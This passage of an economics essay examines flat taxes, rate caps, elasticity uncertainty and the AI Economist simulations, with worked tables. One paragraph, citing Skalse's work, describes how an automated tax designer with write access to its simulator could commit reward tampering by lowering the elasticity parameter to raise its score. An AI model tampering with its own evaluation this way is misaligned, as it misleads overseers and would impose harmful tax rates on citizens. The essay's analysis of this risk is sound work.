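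Whether these mistakes are bad enough to count as exploitation depends on what the designer's rule replaces. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which is about flawed goals rather than flawed simulators, uses the term "reward hacking" only when the optimized policy does worse in reality than a baseline policy. Against a baseline of no tax, only the 80 percent tax on everybody qualifies, and only just. But a country that already had a 35 percent flat tax would have real welfare of 0.492, and every tax in the small table above would lower it, including the 60 percent flat tax.

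### What the flat tax gives up

If the simulator is instead right that the self-employed have an e of 0.1, separate rates of 80 and 44 percent are correct and lose nothing. A flat tax of 60 percent is then too low for the self-employed and too high for employees, and it loses 0.022.

Let p be the probability that the difference between the groups is real. The flat tax loses 0.022 if it is and 0.017 if it isn't, while separate rates lose nothing if it is and 0.052 if it isn't. The flat tax has the lower expected loss when

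0.022 × p + 0.017 × (1 − p) < 0.052 × (1 − p)

which, with unrounded figures, means when p is below about 61 percent. This is a fairly generous threshold for the flat tax, which can be the better choice even if the simulator is more likely right than wrong about the groups. In practice a gap between 80 and 44 percent would also give self-employed people a strong reason to get themselves reclassified as employees, and the example leaves that out.

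The statistical guarantees for simple rules don't include the loss of 0.022. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) obtained an influential one for a designer who picks the rule with the highest average welfare in the data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that they compared this rule with the best rule in the same class. A flat tax can come very close to the best flat tax and still be far from the best tax. The guarantee therefore helps someone who has already decided to use a simple rule, but it doesn't show whether that decision was good.

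A designer who accounted for the doubt about the self-employed could do better than both options. If there is a 50 percent chance that the difference is real, the best separate rates are 60 percent for the self-employed and 44 percent for employees, with an expected loss of 0.011. The expected loss is 0.019 under the flat tax and 0.026 when the designer believes the simulator completely. In this example, the restriction to one rate is a rough substitute for uncertainty that the designer should have put into the model, and it is most useful when the designer has left that uncertainty out.

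### Capping the rate

The next table gives the average loss in four situations, with and without a parameter cap of 60 percent on every rate. In the first two situations the true e is 0.5 for everybody, and in the last two the simulator is right.

| Rule | Simulator wrongly has 0.1 for everybody | Simulator wrongly has 0.1 for the self-employed | The self-employed really have 0.1 | Everybody really has 0.1 |
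|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates, no cap | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat tax, no cap | 0.103 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Separate rates, 60% cap | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Flat tax, 60% cap | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.027 |

The cap reduces the loss from a common error from 0.103 to 0.016, whereas the restriction to a flat tax couldn't reduce that loss. Separate rates with a cap also do better than an uncapped flat tax in three of the four situations, and do worse only if 80 percent is the right rate for everybody.

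In that case the cap causes a loss of 0.027. A designer limited to a flat tax is still better off with the cap unless there is more than about a 76 percent chance that everybody's e is really 0.1. A stricter cap of 50 percent would almost eliminate the loss from the common error, but it would cause a loss of 0.053 if the high rate were right, and the break-even chance would fall to about 66 percent.

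These results overstate the cap's value, because 60 percent happens to lie between the right rate and the wrong one. A 90 percent cap would have had no effect. A cap also can't raise a rate that is too low. If the simulator overstates e at 2.5, the designer sets a flat tax of 14 percent and loses 0.049, and only a minimum rate would help. Understating e does more harm than overstating it by the same factor, so if a government can have only one limit, a cap is more valuable than a minimum.

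Choosing the cap requires evidence from outside the simulator. Suppose an official rules out any rate above the one that raises the most revenue, which is 1/(1 + e). If the official takes e from the simulator, the cap is 91 percent and the designer's 80 percent proposal passes. With an independent and correct estimate of 0.5, the cap is 67 percent and the loss falls from 0.103 to 0.035. The official should also set the cap before seeing the designer's proposal, because people easily find reasons for a slightly higher cap once an attractive result depends on it.

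Past tax changes provide evidence only about the rates that governments have tried. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (2022) deals with a similar problem, choosing who should get a treatment that nobody has had yet. It limits the complexity of the rules to stop them from overfitting the sample. As a separate precaution, which simple rules don't provide, it chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The equivalent for a flat tax would be to work out how badly each rate could turn out across all the values of e consistent with the evidence.

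Economists have studied how strict a cap on government spending should be. Coate (2014), in *Optimal Fiscal Limits*, models a voter who sets a ceiling on public spending before knowing how much he will want, and a politician who may prefer to spend more than the voter does. If the politician's bias is large, the best ceiling equals the amount the voter expects to want. If the bias is smaller, the best ceiling is above that amount. Coate also finds that, for some patterns of uncertainty, the best ceiling is lower for a less biased politician than for a more biased one.

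The politician in this model can exceed the ceiling if the voter agrees, and by then the voter knows how much spending he wants. Coate reports that all actual American tax and spending limits have such an override, usually a larger majority in the legislature or a referendum. An override would make a tax cap less harmful when a high rate is right, because the designer could propose an 80 percent rate and somebody could check e before agreeing. But it might work less well with an automated designer than in the model, where the politician and voter both know the right amount by the time they vote. A designer with a wrong simulator has no indication that it is wrong, and the reviewer may have no better estimate.

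In a version with many periods, Coate finds that a limit on the growth of spending is better than a fixed ceiling. The tax counterpart would be a limit on how far the rate can move in a year. Suppose the flat tax is now 35 percent and the designer can raise it by at most five points a year, so reaching 80 percent would take nine years. If the rate rises to 40 percent in the first year, a simulator with an e of 0.1 predicts that reported income will fall by 0.8 percent, but with a true e of 0.5 it falls by 3.9 percent. A government would have some chance of noticing the gap before the error did much damage, although one year's data also reflect recessions, other policy changes and people who are slow to adjust.

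Caps can also hide information. Besley and Smart (2007), in *Fiscal restraints and voter welfare*, conclude that some restraints on government are desirable only if the politicians in office are likely enough to be benevolent. One reason, in Coate's summary, is that a revenue limit can lead bad politicians to behave like good ones for a while, so voters learn less about whom to remove. Similarly, an official might become suspicious of a simulator if the tax designer using it proposed a rate of 80 percent, but under a 60 percent cap the same simulator would lead to a proposal of 60 percent, which looks much more ordinary. The official could avoid this by asking what rate the designer would have chosen without the cap.

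### The simulator as a hidden parameter

Everything above assumes that the designer takes the simulator as given. A designer who can also choose or adjust the simulator regains much of the freedom that the flat tax removed. With ḡ at 0.6, for example, a designer who wants a flat tax of 70 percent can get it by setting e to 0.17. The published rule still has one parameter, but e is in effect a second one, and few people will look for it in the simulator's settings.

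This can go wrong even if no one wants a particular rate. Suppose the true e is 0.5, and an agency tries four simulators and keeps the one with the highest predicted gain.

| Simulator's e | Flat tax it recommends | Promised gain | Delivered gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.057 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.150 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.228 | −0.006 |

A lower e means a weaker predicted response to taxes, so the promised gain from redistribution rises with each row down the table. Choosing the simulator with the largest promised gain will therefore always select the one with the lowest e, which here is the only one that leaves people worse off than no tax. This is the optimizer's curse again, but in the choice of simulator instead of the choice of tax. Testing a hundred simulators, or letting a search algorithm tune one, would make the problem worse.

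Skalse and colleagues describe a more drastic form of this in reinforcement learning. In reward tampering, which they count as a special case of reward hacking, an agent corrupts the process that produces its score, for example by interfering with a sensor. An automated tax designer with write access to the simulator's parameters could do the same by lowering e. Changing e from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise its score more than any change to the tax.

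A designer who tunes the simulator can reach any flat rate, but can't put a special tax on people earning between $90,000 and $100,000. The restriction to a flat rate therefore still protects small groups from being singled out, though it doesn't protect the population as a whole from a rate that is too high. A cap on the rate does, provided that whoever sets it uses no numbers from the designer's simulator.

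It would also help to require that different bodies build the simulator and run the designer, and that the simulator be chosen by how well it predicted past responses. Neither requirement works if everybody relies on the same mistaken studies.

### Limits on a government that wants revenue

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked which constitutional limits on taxation would restrain a government that collects as much revenue as it can, whatever its citizens want. They called this government Leviathan and presented it as a worst case to plan for, without claiming that every government behaves this way. Unlike the automated designer in the examples above, Leviathan has the wrong goal and knows how people respond to taxes. But both push a tax rate up until something stops them, so a limit that fails against one may well fail against the other.

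Brennan and Buchanan found that requiring the same rate for everyone reduces Leviathan's revenue when people respond differently to taxes. In the two-group example, suppose the true e is 0.1 for the self-employed and 0.5 for employees. A revenue-maximizing government that could set separate rates would tax the self-employed at 91 percent and employees at 67 percent. If it has to use one rate, it chooses about 81 percent and collects roughly 6 percent less. If the two groups respond alike, it loses nothing. By comparison, a 50 percent cap would reduce its revenue by about a quarter.

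The book's closing chapter, reprinted as Buchanan (2000), *Toward Authentic Tax Reform*, concedes that a requirement of proportional rates "may not seriously constrain" Leviathan. Its example is American constitutional law, which would presumably stop the government from confiscating Mr. A's income while leaving Mr. B, in the same position, untaxed, but would not stop it from confiscating both incomes. A flat tax likewise prevents the designer from singling out a group whose behavior the simulator gets wrong, but still allows an 80 percent rate on everyone.

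A flat tax could even increase what Leviathan takes. Brennan and Buchanan argue that a proportional tax on a broad base can usually raise more revenue than a steeply progressive tax on a similar base. They also defend some loopholes, if citizens write them into the constitution in advance, because high rates raise less revenue when people can escape the tax. In the terms used here, loopholes raise e. Cardato and Richman (1986), in *Tax Rate vs. Tax Base*, similarly criticized fellow libertarians who had come to favor a flat tax on every form of income. Such a reform changes the form of the tax but also lowers e, which can push the rate up.

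The case for proportional rates is stronger if the government is less extreme than Leviathan. Friedrich Hayek wanted them because he thought laws should apply equally to everyone. Brennan and Buchanan accept that such rates could prevent discrimination between groups when politicians pay the same taxes as other citizens. An automated designer pays no taxes, so it lacks this restraint.

Limits on the rate itself were already popular when the book came out. In 1978 Californians voted two to one for Proposition 13, which capped the tax on real property at 1 percent of its market value. Brennan and Buchanan recognize that a government under such a cap will turn to uncapped taxes. They still expect the cap to reduce Leviathan's total revenue, because Leviathan was already taking as much as possible from every other tax.

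Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, disputes this last assumption. He supposes that voters will remove any government that leaves the median voter below a minimum level of wellbeing. The government taxes people down to that minimum, so it still has room to raise some taxes. If a constitution then caps one tax, the government raises another until the median voter is back at the minimum. Revenue falls, but the voter is no better off, because the new mix of taxes distorts behavior more and the extra waste cancels out the lower tax bill. Under other realistic restrictions, he argues, the limits can leave citizens worse off.

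Evidence from real governments hasn't resolved the dispute. Many researchers tested the Leviathan view by checking whether countries with more decentralized taxation, and so more competition between local governments, had smaller governments. Brülhart and Jametti (2019) note that economists have come to see a major identification problem in this approach. According to a survey that Coate quotes, direct studies of American tax and spending limits find them "modestly effective" at slowing the growth of government, though the evidence is somewhat mixed.

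Apolte's assumption fits an automated designer better than Brennan and Buchanan's does. A designer that maximizes simulated welfare stops raising taxes when simulated welfare peaks, so it usually has other taxes it could still raise. Suppose the simulator sets e at 0.1 for everyone, and the government caps the income tax at 60 percent but also lets the designer set a sales tax. The designer can then add a sales tax that doubles all shop prices. People keep 40 cents of each extra dollar they earn, which buys only what 20 cents used to buy. The combined tax is 80 percent again and the loss is back to 0.103, even though both taxes are flat and the income tax is within its cap.

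## Calibrated models: setting the rate when the elasticity is uncertain

A cap limits the designer's choice of rate from outside the simulator. The designer could also allow for uncertainty about e inside the simulator, instead of assuming one known value. It would then have to pick a single tax rate for several possible populations, each with its own e. Economists have developed several ways to do this, and they disagree even about whether uncertainty should raise or lower the rate.

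### Averaging over the possible elasticities

Economists usually handle uncertainty about e by finding the best tax for a central estimate and then checking whether other values would change it much. Lockwood and colleagues object that these checks seldom lead anyone to adjust the recommended policy. They want the designer to assign a probability to each possible value of e and choose the tax with the highest expected welfare.

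For a flat tax whose rate and grant both stay fixed whatever e turns out to be, this gives

t/(1 − t) = (1 − ḡ)/[ē × (1 + C)]

Here ē is the average of the possible elasticities, and C is the covariance, across the possibilities, between the elasticity and average income, each divided by its own mean. If C were zero, this would be the earlier formula with ē as the elasticity. C is negative when average income is low in the cases where e is high, and a negative C raises the rate.

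People who respond strongly to a high tax end up with less income to tax. If e is high, a further increase drives away a large share of a small tax base, whereas a low e means losing a smaller share of a larger base. The larger base matters more for expected revenue, so the designer should give the low elasticity extra weight. Multiplying ē by 1 + C does this because it gives the income-weighted average elasticity.

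Suppose a country has a 35 percent flat tax and ḡ is 0.6. The designer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the elasticity e is 0.1 and a 30 percent chance that it is 1.1. The average is 0.4, and the best rate for that elasticity is 50 percent. But a 55 percent tax would leave income 4 percent below today's level if e is 0.1 and 33 percent below it if e is 1.1. If the average is also weighted by these incomes, it falls to 0.33, and the best rate is 55 percent.

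If the current tax were 70 percent, the same beliefs would lower the rate. After a tax cut from that level, a responsive population would earn much more than an unresponsive one, so the income-weighted elasticity rises to 0.55 and the best rate is 42 percent. Lockwood and colleagues note that the result depends on the starting point, and they find that uncertainty raises the recommended American tax rates partly because current rates are below the ones their model recommends.

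In both countries, a designer certain that the elasticity was 0.1 would set the rate at 80 percent. Here the designer thinks 0.1 is much more likely than 1.1, but the 30 percent chance of 1.1 lowers the rate by at least 25 percentage points.

Lockwood and colleagues use the same probabilities in an example with two types of worker, at the 25th and 75th percentiles of American incomes.

| Policy | Flat tax | Grant |
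|---|---|---|
| Current system | 16.87% | $12,863 |
| Best for the average elasticity of 0.4 | 42.88% | $16,714 |
| Highest expected welfare, budget balances on average | 47.18% | $18,187 |
| Highest expected welfare, budget always balances | 45.17% | $19,626 if e is 0.1, $12,945 if e is 1.1 |

In the third row, the government pays the same grant in either case and runs a deficit if e turns out to be 1.1. In the last row, it has to cut the grant instead. People are poorer when e is 1.1 and need the grant more, but a higher tax also reduces income most in that case. The designer therefore chooses a rate two points lower.

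Lockwood and colleagues needed more realistic probabilities for their main results, so they ran a pilot survey of nine prominent public finance economists. They asked about the response to a tax change of more than five percentage points after at least 30 years. Each economist divided 100 percent probability among six ranges of e. The average answers were as follows.

| Elasticity | Average probability |
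|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 11.7% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 21.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 21.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 8.4% |
| Above 2 | 3.8% |

These probabilities imply an average e of 0.57. Lockwood and colleagues used them in a model that can set a different marginal rate at every income, and compared the result with the best schedule for an e of exactly 0.57. Accounting for the uncertainty raised top marginal rates by 5 to 7 percentage points. If the budget has to balance only on average, the increase is 7 points and the welfare gain is worth 0.7 percent of consumption, or $138 billion a year. If the budget always has to balance, the gain is 0.2 percent, or $37 billion, and people end up worse off in some of the cases where e is high.

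Top rates rise because a high elasticity e would reduce incomes under the new tax. If many people in a simulated population still earn $300,000, e is therefore more likely to be low, and the designer can tax that income more heavily. The reverse holds at lower incomes.

Uncertainty about e changes the best flat tax rate less. With the survey's probabilities, a current rate of 35 percent and ḡ at 0.6, the best flat rate is 43 percent, compared with 41 percent for an e of exactly 0.57. Nine economists are too few to make the exact probabilities reliable. But a designer who used them would set a rate close to 44 percent, which is the right rate if the true e is 0.5, and would have no reason to propose 80 percent.

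### Planning for the worst case

*Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity* (Bhandari, Borovička and Yao, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about high incomes. It borrows a method that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics. The government chooses a tax schedule as if an opponent would then change the population to make that schedule perform as badly as possible. The opponent faces a penalty that grows with the statistical distance between the altered population and the one the government expected, so the opponent prefers changes that would be hard to detect in data.

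In the main version, the government knows how people respond to taxes but doubts its figures on how many people have each level of earning ability. Without this doubt, the best marginal rate on the highest incomes is about 70 to 75 percent in standard models. With any doubt, however small, the best marginal rate falls toward zero as income rises without limit.

The opponent's strategy explains this result. A very high earner pays so much tax that removing one greatly reduces revenue. But such people are so rare that removing most of them barely changes the overall distribution, so the penalty is small. The government therefore plans for a population with fewer of them. A high marginal rate at, say, $1 million then raises less revenue, because fewer people earn more than that and would pay the higher rate on that slice of their income. At high enough incomes, the rate falls by about two thirds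 each time income rises tenfold.

A limit at infinite income is little guide to the rates for actual taxpayers, so Bhandari and colleagues also calculated a whole tax schedule. They measured how much the American income distribution changed within each five-year window between 1966 and 2015, and used the window with the least change to set the amount of doubt. Below the average income, doubt makes almost no difference to the rates. The marginal rate peaks at 57.5 percent, at 7.5 times the average income, and falls to about 41 percent at 100 times the average, where a government with no doubt would charge 70 percent. Compared with the schedule that government would set, output is about 2 percent higher, but the poorest households get about 8 percent less in transfers. If the median window sets the amount of doubt instead, the peak is 54.3 percent.

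The zero limit also depends on how the penalty measures distance. If the government is confident that the top of the distribution will keep its usual thick-tailed shape, a different penalty is appropriate, and the marginal rate levels off at a little under 60 percent, still well below the rate the government would set if it had no doubts. So the advice to tax high earners less is more robust than the zero limit.

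A designer limited to a flat tax can't lower the rate only at the top, but the same doubt still affects the flat rate through ḡ. If the richest of the three workers from earlier would earn $80,000 without a tax instead of $130,000, the poorer two have a larger share of total income, so ḡ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 with the same welfare weights. With e at 0.5, the best flat rate falls from 44 to 37.5 percent.

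The two papers give opposite advice partly because they model different kinds of uncertainty. Lockwood and colleagues consider uncertainty about a single elasticity that everyone shares, and they pair each possible value with a distribution of earning ability that fits today's incomes. In their main version, Bhandari and colleagues consider uncertainty about the distribution itself. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Bhandari and colleagues also study a government that is unsure about elasticities. In that version, the opponent makes high earners especially responsive to tax, and the best marginal rate drops to 37 percent at 20 times the average income and 24 percent at 100 times, compared with about 68 percent without doubt. The income distribution hardly changes, so the lower rates come from uncertainty about behavior. Unlike in Lockwood and colleagues' model, though, the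 elasticity can differ between rich and poor.

The other difference is what each designer does with its doubt. Someone who averages gives bad cases their probability and no more. Someone who plans for the worst case acts as if it were going to happen. This alone can reverse the direction, even for a single shared elasticity. Suppose e could be 0.1, 0.5 or 1, with equal chances, and ḡ is 0.6. Plugging in the average e gives a flat tax of 43 percent. Maximizing expected welfare raises it to 47 percent. A designer who maximizes welfare in the worst case always prepares for an e of 1, and lowers it to 29 percent. (These figures, like those in the earlier tables, assume that all the possible populations would earn the same with no tax.)

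Lockwood and colleagues compare this disagreement to an older one about justice. John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose rules that favor the worst-off person, and Kenneth Arrow replied that this would require an extreme fear of risk. Worst-case planning does have the advantage of not requiring probabilities. A government can assign them fairly easily to six ranges of e, but it would struggle to do so for every shape that a country's income distribution might take.

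### Keeping the largest regret small

A designer may be able to give a range for e but not the probability of each value. Manski (2012) studies this kind of choice for a planner who must decide how much tax money to spend on infrastructure and has seen results only under the current policy. He compares four ways to choose, including by expected welfare, by the worst case, and by a mixture of the best and worst cases.

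The fourth, minimax regret, picks the tax rate that minimizes the largest possible loss across the range, where each loss is measured against the best rate for the true e.

Suppose e could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, and ḡ is again 0.6. A 50 percent tax would lose 0.053 if e is 0.1, where the best rate is 80 percent, and 0.032 if e is 1, where the best rate is 29 percent. Raising the tax reduces the larger loss, so the designer should set a higher rate. A rate of 55 percent is slightly too high, because the losses become 0.040 and 0.049. At 53 percent both losses are 0.043, and every value of e between 0.1 and 1 causes a smaller loss.

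| How the designer chooses | Flat tax | Loss if e is 0.1 | Loss if e is 0.5 | Loss if e is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rate for the average e | 43% | 0.074 | under 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Highest expected welfare | 47% | 0.061 | under 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Minimax regret | 53% | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Best worst case | 29% | 0.121 | 0.014 | 0 |

If the true e is 0.5, all four methods do far better than the 80 percent tax, which loses 0.103. Choosing among them matters less than considering that e could be 0.5 or 1. Even the crudest method, plugging in the average, loses almost nothing here. Unlike the others, worst-case planning gives up a great deal if e turns out to be low, because it does not take into account what a higher tax could have achieved.

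### Learning the rate by trial

All these methods choose the rate once. A government could instead change the rate in steps and observe the results. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study this approach in a deliberately simple model. People arrive one at a time, each with a private limit on the tax they would pay to buy a good. An algorithm sets a tax for each person, and its only feedback is whether that person buys. Welfare is tax revenue plus a weighted measure of buyers' gains.

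The algorithm doesn't need a prior or a range for the elasticity. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that its average loss, compared with the best fixed tax, shrinks toward zero even if people's limits on what they will pay follow no pattern. A shop choosing between a low and a high price would learn faster than a government choosing between a low and a high tax, because the shop can try each price and compare takings. The government also has to keep testing the taxes in between, even if it already knows that they are worse than either, to find out how much buyers gain from the lower tax.

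Faster learning is possible when people's limits come from a stable distribution and welfare is a concave function of the tax. A different algorithm achieves this by keeping an interval that very probably contains the best tax, testing taxes only inside that interval, and narrowing it over time. Welfare in the flat-tax example is concave for any e up to 1, so faster learning might be possible there.

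A national income tax is much harder to experiment with. Data on a million taxpayers who all face a 40 percent rate reveal very little about how they would behave at 60 percent. Vairo (2025) points out that governments rarely have much freedom to vary their tax schedules, which makes it difficult to estimate elasticities without strong assumptions. The algorithm also receives each person's full response before it sets the next tax, whereas real taxpayers may take years to change careers, retire early or find an accountant who can lower their tax bill.

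Suppose the true long-run e is 0.5, but each year people close only a fifth of the gap between their current income and the income they will eventually settle on. The government raises a 35 percent flat tax to 40 percent and holds it there. The next table sets ḡ at 0.6 and shows what a designer would conclude by treating the response so far as complete.

| Years since the increase | Fall in income | Elasticity the designer infers | Rate it would recommend |
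|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.10 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.34 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.45 | 47% |
| Eventually | 3.9% | 0.50 | 44% |

After one year, the data exactly match a simulator with e set to 0.1. If people adjusted at once, the gap between a 0.8 and a 3.9 percent fall could have exposed the error, but that gap hasn't appeared yet. Waiting ten years gives a good answer in this example, but in a real country a decade of recessions, new technology and other tax changes would obscure a 3.5 percent fall. Lockwood and colleagues note that most research measures responses over one to five years, so it also misses slower responses.

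A more impatient designer might raise the tax by five points every year and re-estimate e from the latest year's fall in income. The delayed effects of earlier increases then add to each year's fall, and by the fifth year the estimate has reached 0.29. The tax is then 60 percent, and the formula no longer gives a higher rate. The long-run loss at 60 percent is 0.016, much less than the 0.103 at 80 percent, so even impatient learning does protect against the original error. But the tax is still 16 points too high, and if it stays there, income will continue to fall from 72 to 63 percent of its untaxed level. If the government now cut the tax slightly, income would still keep falling, and a designer who looked only at the latest year might conclude that tax cuts make people earn less.

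### Where the range comes from

Maximizing expected welfare requires probabilities for e, while minimax regret and worst-case planning require a range. An automated designer might well take these from the simulator it already has. Suppose the simulator sets e to 0.1, the true value is 0.5, and the designer allows for error by considering values from 0.05 to 0.2, which is half to double the simulator's figure. The next table compares this range with the wider one used above. To calculate expected welfare, the designer assigns equal probabilities to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the narrow range and to 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the wide one.

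| Method | Rate, range 0.05 to 0.2 | Real loss | Rate, range 0.1 to 1 | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected welfare | 78% | 0.092 | 47% | under 0.001 |
| Minimax regret | 78% | 0.093 | 53% | 0.005 |
| Best worst case | 67% | 0.035 | 29% | 0.014 |

With the narrow range, two of the three methods recommend almost the same tax as a designer who is certain of e would choose. Under minimax regret, the calculated maximum loss from the 78 percent tax is 0.013, but the real loss is about seven times that. Worst-case planning does better because it always uses the highest e in the range, but its rate is still 22 points too high. If the simulator's e were too high, worst-case planning would make the error worse, because it would lower a rate that was already too low.

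A designer who considers the true elasticity possible but gives it little weight can still set the wrong rate. If e is really 0.5, a designer who gives that value a 10 percent chance and is 90 percent sure that e is 0.1 sets the tax at 76 percent when maximizing expected welfare, and loses 0.080. Averaging over many published estimates may not help if all the studies share a fault, such as measuring only the first few years of a response.

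Widening the range can also increase the loss. If the designer starts with a range of 0.1 to 1 and moves the lower end to zero, the minimax regret rate rises from 53 to 70 percent. The best tax when e is zero is nearly 100 percent, so any moderate tax has a large regret there. The real loss rises from 0.005 to 0.048. Moving the upper end to 2.5 instead lowers the rate to 44 percent, which happens to be right. In these examples, the minimax regret rate depends only on the two ends of the range, so choosing them is very nearly the same as choosing the tax.

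As with a parameter cap, the evidence has to come from outside the simulator. The survey by Lockwood and colleagues shows one way to get it. It asked people who had no part in building the tax model, and their answers gave about a 12 percent probability that e is above 1. Learning by trial also uses outside evidence, but the designer still has to assume how quickly people adjust. If that assumption comes from a simulator in which everyone adjusts within a year, the designer will read a first-year fall of 0.8 percent as the complete response and take it as proof that e is 0.1.

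## Simulation experiments: AI tax designers and their simulated taxpayers

In the examples so far, a value entered for e determined how the simulated taxpayers responded to tax. The simulators that AI researchers have built since 2020 usually have no such setting. Each worker is a learning program or a language model that decides how much to work, and the elasticity results from those decisions. To find it, a designer has to run the simulation at several tax rates and measure how income changes, much as an economist would in a real country.

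### The AI Economist's workers and planner

Much of this research starts from the AI Economist, whose first version appeared in 2020 and whose journal version appeared in 2022. Zheng and colleagues built two economies for it. In the simpler one, 100 workers each choose once how many hours to work. A worker with an hourly wage w who works l hours at a tax rate t gets a score of

(1 − t) × w × l − 0.0005 × l^3.5

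plus an equal share of the tax revenue. The second term is the cost of effort, which rises steeply as hours get long. Workers do best if they stop when the pay for a little more work just covers the extra effort. Solving for l shows that hours, and therefore income, are proportional to (1 − t)^(1/2.5). The elasticity is 1/2.5, or 0.4, for every worker.

Changing the exponent from 3.5 to 3 would make the elasticity e 0.5, and changing it to 11 would make e 0.1. Choosing the exponent therefore also sets the elasticity, though someone reading the settings could easily miss this.

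In the second economy, Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten workers move around a grid, collect stone and wood, sell them to each other, and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort, and building takes ten times as much as moving one step. Without being assigned jobs, the skilled workers learn to buy materials and build, while the others learn to gather materials and sell them.

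The planner is a neural network that receives data on incomes, market prices and what each worker owns, but not on workers' skills. It sets new rates for the seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the government shares out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learn together over about a billion simulated time steps.

Zheng and colleagues found that very high taxes early in training could discourage the workers from learning to earn at all. They therefore capped every rate at 10 percent at first and gradually raised the limit. This limit is a parameter cap, but it was meant to stabilize training, and by the end the planner could set any rate up to 100 percent.

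### A whole tax schedule from one elasticity

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with no tax, with a schedule based on US federal rates from 2018, and with a schedule based on Saez's work. The last of these uses the version of the optimal-rate formula that lets the rate vary with income:

rate at income z = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z. The term a compares the income people earn around z with the number of people who earn more than z. A high a makes a tax at z less attractive, because the tax discourages many of the people it reaches and collects money from few others. For a flat tax, a is one and G is ḡ, which gives the simpler earlier formula.

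The computer can calculate G and a directly from the simulated incomes, but not the elasticity e. Zheng and colleagues tried to measure a separate elasticity at each level of income, but the estimates were so noisy that training became unstable, so they used a single value for everybody. The next table uses invented figures for G and a to show how this single value affects a tax schedule.

| Position in the income distribution | G | a | Rate if e is 0.87 | Rate if e is 3 |
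|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.3 | 28% | 10% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 1 | 31% | 12% |
| High | 0.3 | 2 | 29% | 10% |

Raising e from 0.87 to 3 lowers every rate by almost two thirds. The schedule has seven rates but only one free parameter, e, so tuning it means choosing from a very small class of rules.

### Measured at 0.87, best at 3

To measure the elasticity, Zheng and colleagues trained the workers under a range of fixed flat taxes and recorded total income under each. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

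log(total income) = e × log(1 − t) + constant

With four workers, the slope was about 0.87. Estimating e from such a slope is standard, and it should work better here than in a real country because the experimenter sets the tax and nothing else changes.

They also tried the formula with many values of e, training the workers under each resulting schedule and recording social welfare. Welfare was highest when e was about 3, more than three times the measured elasticity. This held for both of their welfare measures, although they did only three training runs for each value.

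Zheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch "in significant part" to the ways workers affect each other. The most skilled builder is the main customer for everyone else's stone and wood. When the planner raises the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only that builder pays the higher rate, but the builder then buys less stone and wood. Prices and sales fall, and so do the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who never earn close to 204 coins.

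Saez's formula leaves this out because it assumes that each person's choices affect others only through tax revenue. By the envelope theorem, a builder who cuts back loses almost nothing, but a gatherer who then gets a lower price for stone earns less for the same effort.

The flat-tax formula shows roughly how large this effect would have to be. With ḡ at 0.6, the best rate is 31 percent if e is 0.87 and 12 percent if e is 3. For 12 percent to be the best rate when the true elasticity is 0.87, each dollar of income that workers give up would have to cost other people about 29 cents, on top of the lost tax revenue. That seems possible in an economy of four people who depend on each other's trade, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure it.

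Other causes probably contributed. The workers learned to save tax by moving income between years, which Zheng and colleagues call tax gaming. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 percent on everything else. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 coins in tax. A worker who earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next pays 80 on the same total. A flat tax offers no such saving, so an elasticity measured under flat taxes can't include this response, which some schedules with several brackets would provoke. Creedy's warning that e depends on the tax code therefore applies inside a simulator too. With only four workers, the estimates of G and a may also be rough, and tuning e could partly compensate for that.

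An elasticity of 3 works well in the formula, but it doesn't describe how the workers behave. If the flat tax rose from 30 to 40 percent, an elasticity of 3 would predict a 37 percent fall in total income. With the measured elasticity of 0.87, the fall is about 13 percent. In this simulator, an official who used the measured elasticity would still have got lower welfare than one who tried values until welfare stopped rising, because the wrong elasticity made up for something the formula left out.

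This correction depends on the economy it came from. If somebody mistook 3 for workers' actual elasticity and used it to set a flat tax for the population in the earlier examples, where the true e is 0.5 and ḡ is 0.6, the rate would be 12 percent instead of 44 percent. The loss would be 0.055, more than half of the possible gain from redistribution. This error makes the tax too low, whereas an agency that picks its simulator by the largest predicted gain, as in an earlier example, sets the tax too high. The errors differ because the agency changes how the simulated people behave, while Zheng and colleagues changed only the formula.

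### What the seven-bracket planner gained

In the four-worker economy, the AI planner beat the tuned formula by 8 percent on the measure that adds up the workers' wellbeing and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by income. With ten workers, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent. The comparison is fairly generous to the formula, because Zheng and colleagues used the value of e that scored best in each setting. The AI planner would have led by more against a formula that used the measured elasticity.

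This is close to a comparison of two rule classes, one with seven free rates and the other with one free number. But the AI planner also had other advantages, such as being able to respond to prices and to each worker's holdings. Zheng and colleagues also scored both schedules in the simulator that had produced them, so the 8 and 12 percent gains assume that workers behave as they did when the schedules were designed. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the lead would remain if the workers behaved a little differently.

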